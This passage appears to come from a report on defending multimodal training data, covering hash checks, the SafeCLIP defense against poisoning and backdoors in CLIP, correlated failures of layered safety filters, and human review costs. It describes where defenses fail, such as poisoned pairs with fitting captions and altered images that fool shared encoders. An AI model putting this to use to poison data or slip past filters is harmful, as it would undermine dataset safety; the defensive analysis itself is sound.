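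The main drawback of a strict hash check is that it discards harmless pictures. Conceptual Captions, one of the Google datasets, had 3.3 million pictures in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of what was available, though nearly all of them had probably changed for innocent reasons.

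Comparing perceptual hashes would save many of those pictures, but it would again let an attacker add a poisoned picture whose hash falls within the threshold. The laboratory attacks show that this is feasible.

Rerunning the safety and caption filters on every changed file would also keep more data, but poisoned files with harmless content could still pass. Distributing the images themselves would remove the problem, though storage costs, privacy and copyright make this difficult for billions of them.

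### Keeping poison out during training

A developer can still try to stop a model from learning poison that is already in the dataset. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) describes SafeCLIP, a way to do this for CLIP. The method is unrelated to Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned to respond less to unsafe content.

CLIP normally learns by pulling each picture's embedding towards that of its caption. A poisoned pair might join a picture of a cat to a caption about a plane. A few such pairs can be enough, and in one experiment with poison in 0.01% of the data, poisoned pairs became indistinguishable from clean ones after a single pass. The method therefore has to separate them before normal training starts:

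1. The model trains for five passes on pictures alone and captions alone. The cat picture moves towards other cats, and the caption moves towards other captions about planes.
2. The model sees all the pairs once, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This links pictures and captions loosely, without giving the poison time to take hold.
3. A statistical model sorts the pairs by similarity into a safe set and a risky set.
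4. Normal training uses only the safe set. The model continues to learn from risky pictures and captions separately, and the safe set grows as training proceeds.

In tests on three caption datasets, this defense reduced the success rate of attacks on a chosen picture from 93.75% to 0%, and that of backdoor attacks from up to 100% to 0%. The model performed about as well on ordinary tasks as one trained normally.

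These results are strong, but the attacks tested were established ones in which the caption names the wrong thing, and the sorting depends on that mismatch. A poisoned picture with a fitting caption, such as a backpack with a small added logo, should look like any other good pair. TraceGuard did poorly against informed attackers, which is a reason to expect weaker protection against poison designed to pass the sorting step.

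It is also uncertain how well the method would work at web scale. The largest of the three datasets had about 3 million pairs. In the best result, 0.000375% of the safe set was still poison after sorting, which is a handful of items in a dataset that small. In a safe set of 400 million, the same share would be 1,500 items, more than the 1,000 images that were enough to attack CLIP in the earlier experiment. Fewer would presumably remain if the attacker had planted fewer, but the published percentages do not show how many.

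Other approaches have clearer weaknesses. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman report that their group's earlier method, RoCLIP, can make the trained model considerably worse. CleanCLIP, which repairs a poisoned model by training it further on clean data, can increase an attack's success if the data still contains poison. Another defense deletes pairs that a clean CLIP model scores poorly, but it requires access to such a model, and the right cut-off depends on the attack.

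### Why some layers fail together

Developers can combine defenses so that one filter might catch what another misses. If one filter misses 30% of altered pictures and another misses 20%, and their failures are unrelated, only 6% of the pictures get past both (0.3 × 0.2). If every picture the second filter misses also gets past the first, 20% get past both, and the first filter adds nothing.

Filters that share an encoder are likely to fail together. A safety classifier, a caption check and a nearest-neighbour search may all use the same embedding, as the first two did in LAION's pipeline. If an attacker alters a prohibited picture so that its embedding matches a harmless one's, none of these filters can tell the two apart, and adding another classifier that uses the same embedding cannot help.

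Croce and colleagues tested a detector that combined two different encoders. Used alone, one encoder missed 71.8% of the altered unsafe images and the other missed 17.2%. Both missed 9.0% of the images, less than the 12.3% expected if their failures were unrelated, so the second encoder added real protection in this test.

Different encoders can share weaknesses, which is why attacks prepared on public CLIP models also worked on closed vision-language models. A perceptual hash complements a CLIP classifier better than a second encoder does because it works on a different principle, but it covers only listed pictures. The cryptographic check at download, the hash list and the safety classifier have the least in common, and each stops something the others cannot.

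Each added layer also discards more harmless pictures, because a picture has to pass them all. The combined detector therefore rejected 10.4% of safe pictures, compared with 1.8% for LAION's classifier alone.

### What human review costs

Human reviewers are hard to fool with the alterations that defeat hashes and encoders. However, reviewers who check only flagged items can remove false positives but never see the prohibited pictures that passed every filter.

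Reviewing everything the combined detector rejected would be impractical, since 610 million pictures would take one person about 5,000 working years at one minute each. Reviewing only the pictures on which its two halves disagree would still take too long. The robust detector rejected 7.8% of safe pictures and LAION's classifier rejected 1.8%, so they must disagree on at least 6% of them. In a collection the size of LAION-5B, that is about 350 million pictures, or 2,900 working years of review.

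Reviewing hash matches is feasible, even for as many as Amazon's scan produced. But reviewers are hard to find, because few people are legally allowed to view the material and it is distressing to see.

For poison, human review offers little protection at any price, as the study of logos added to training pictures found.
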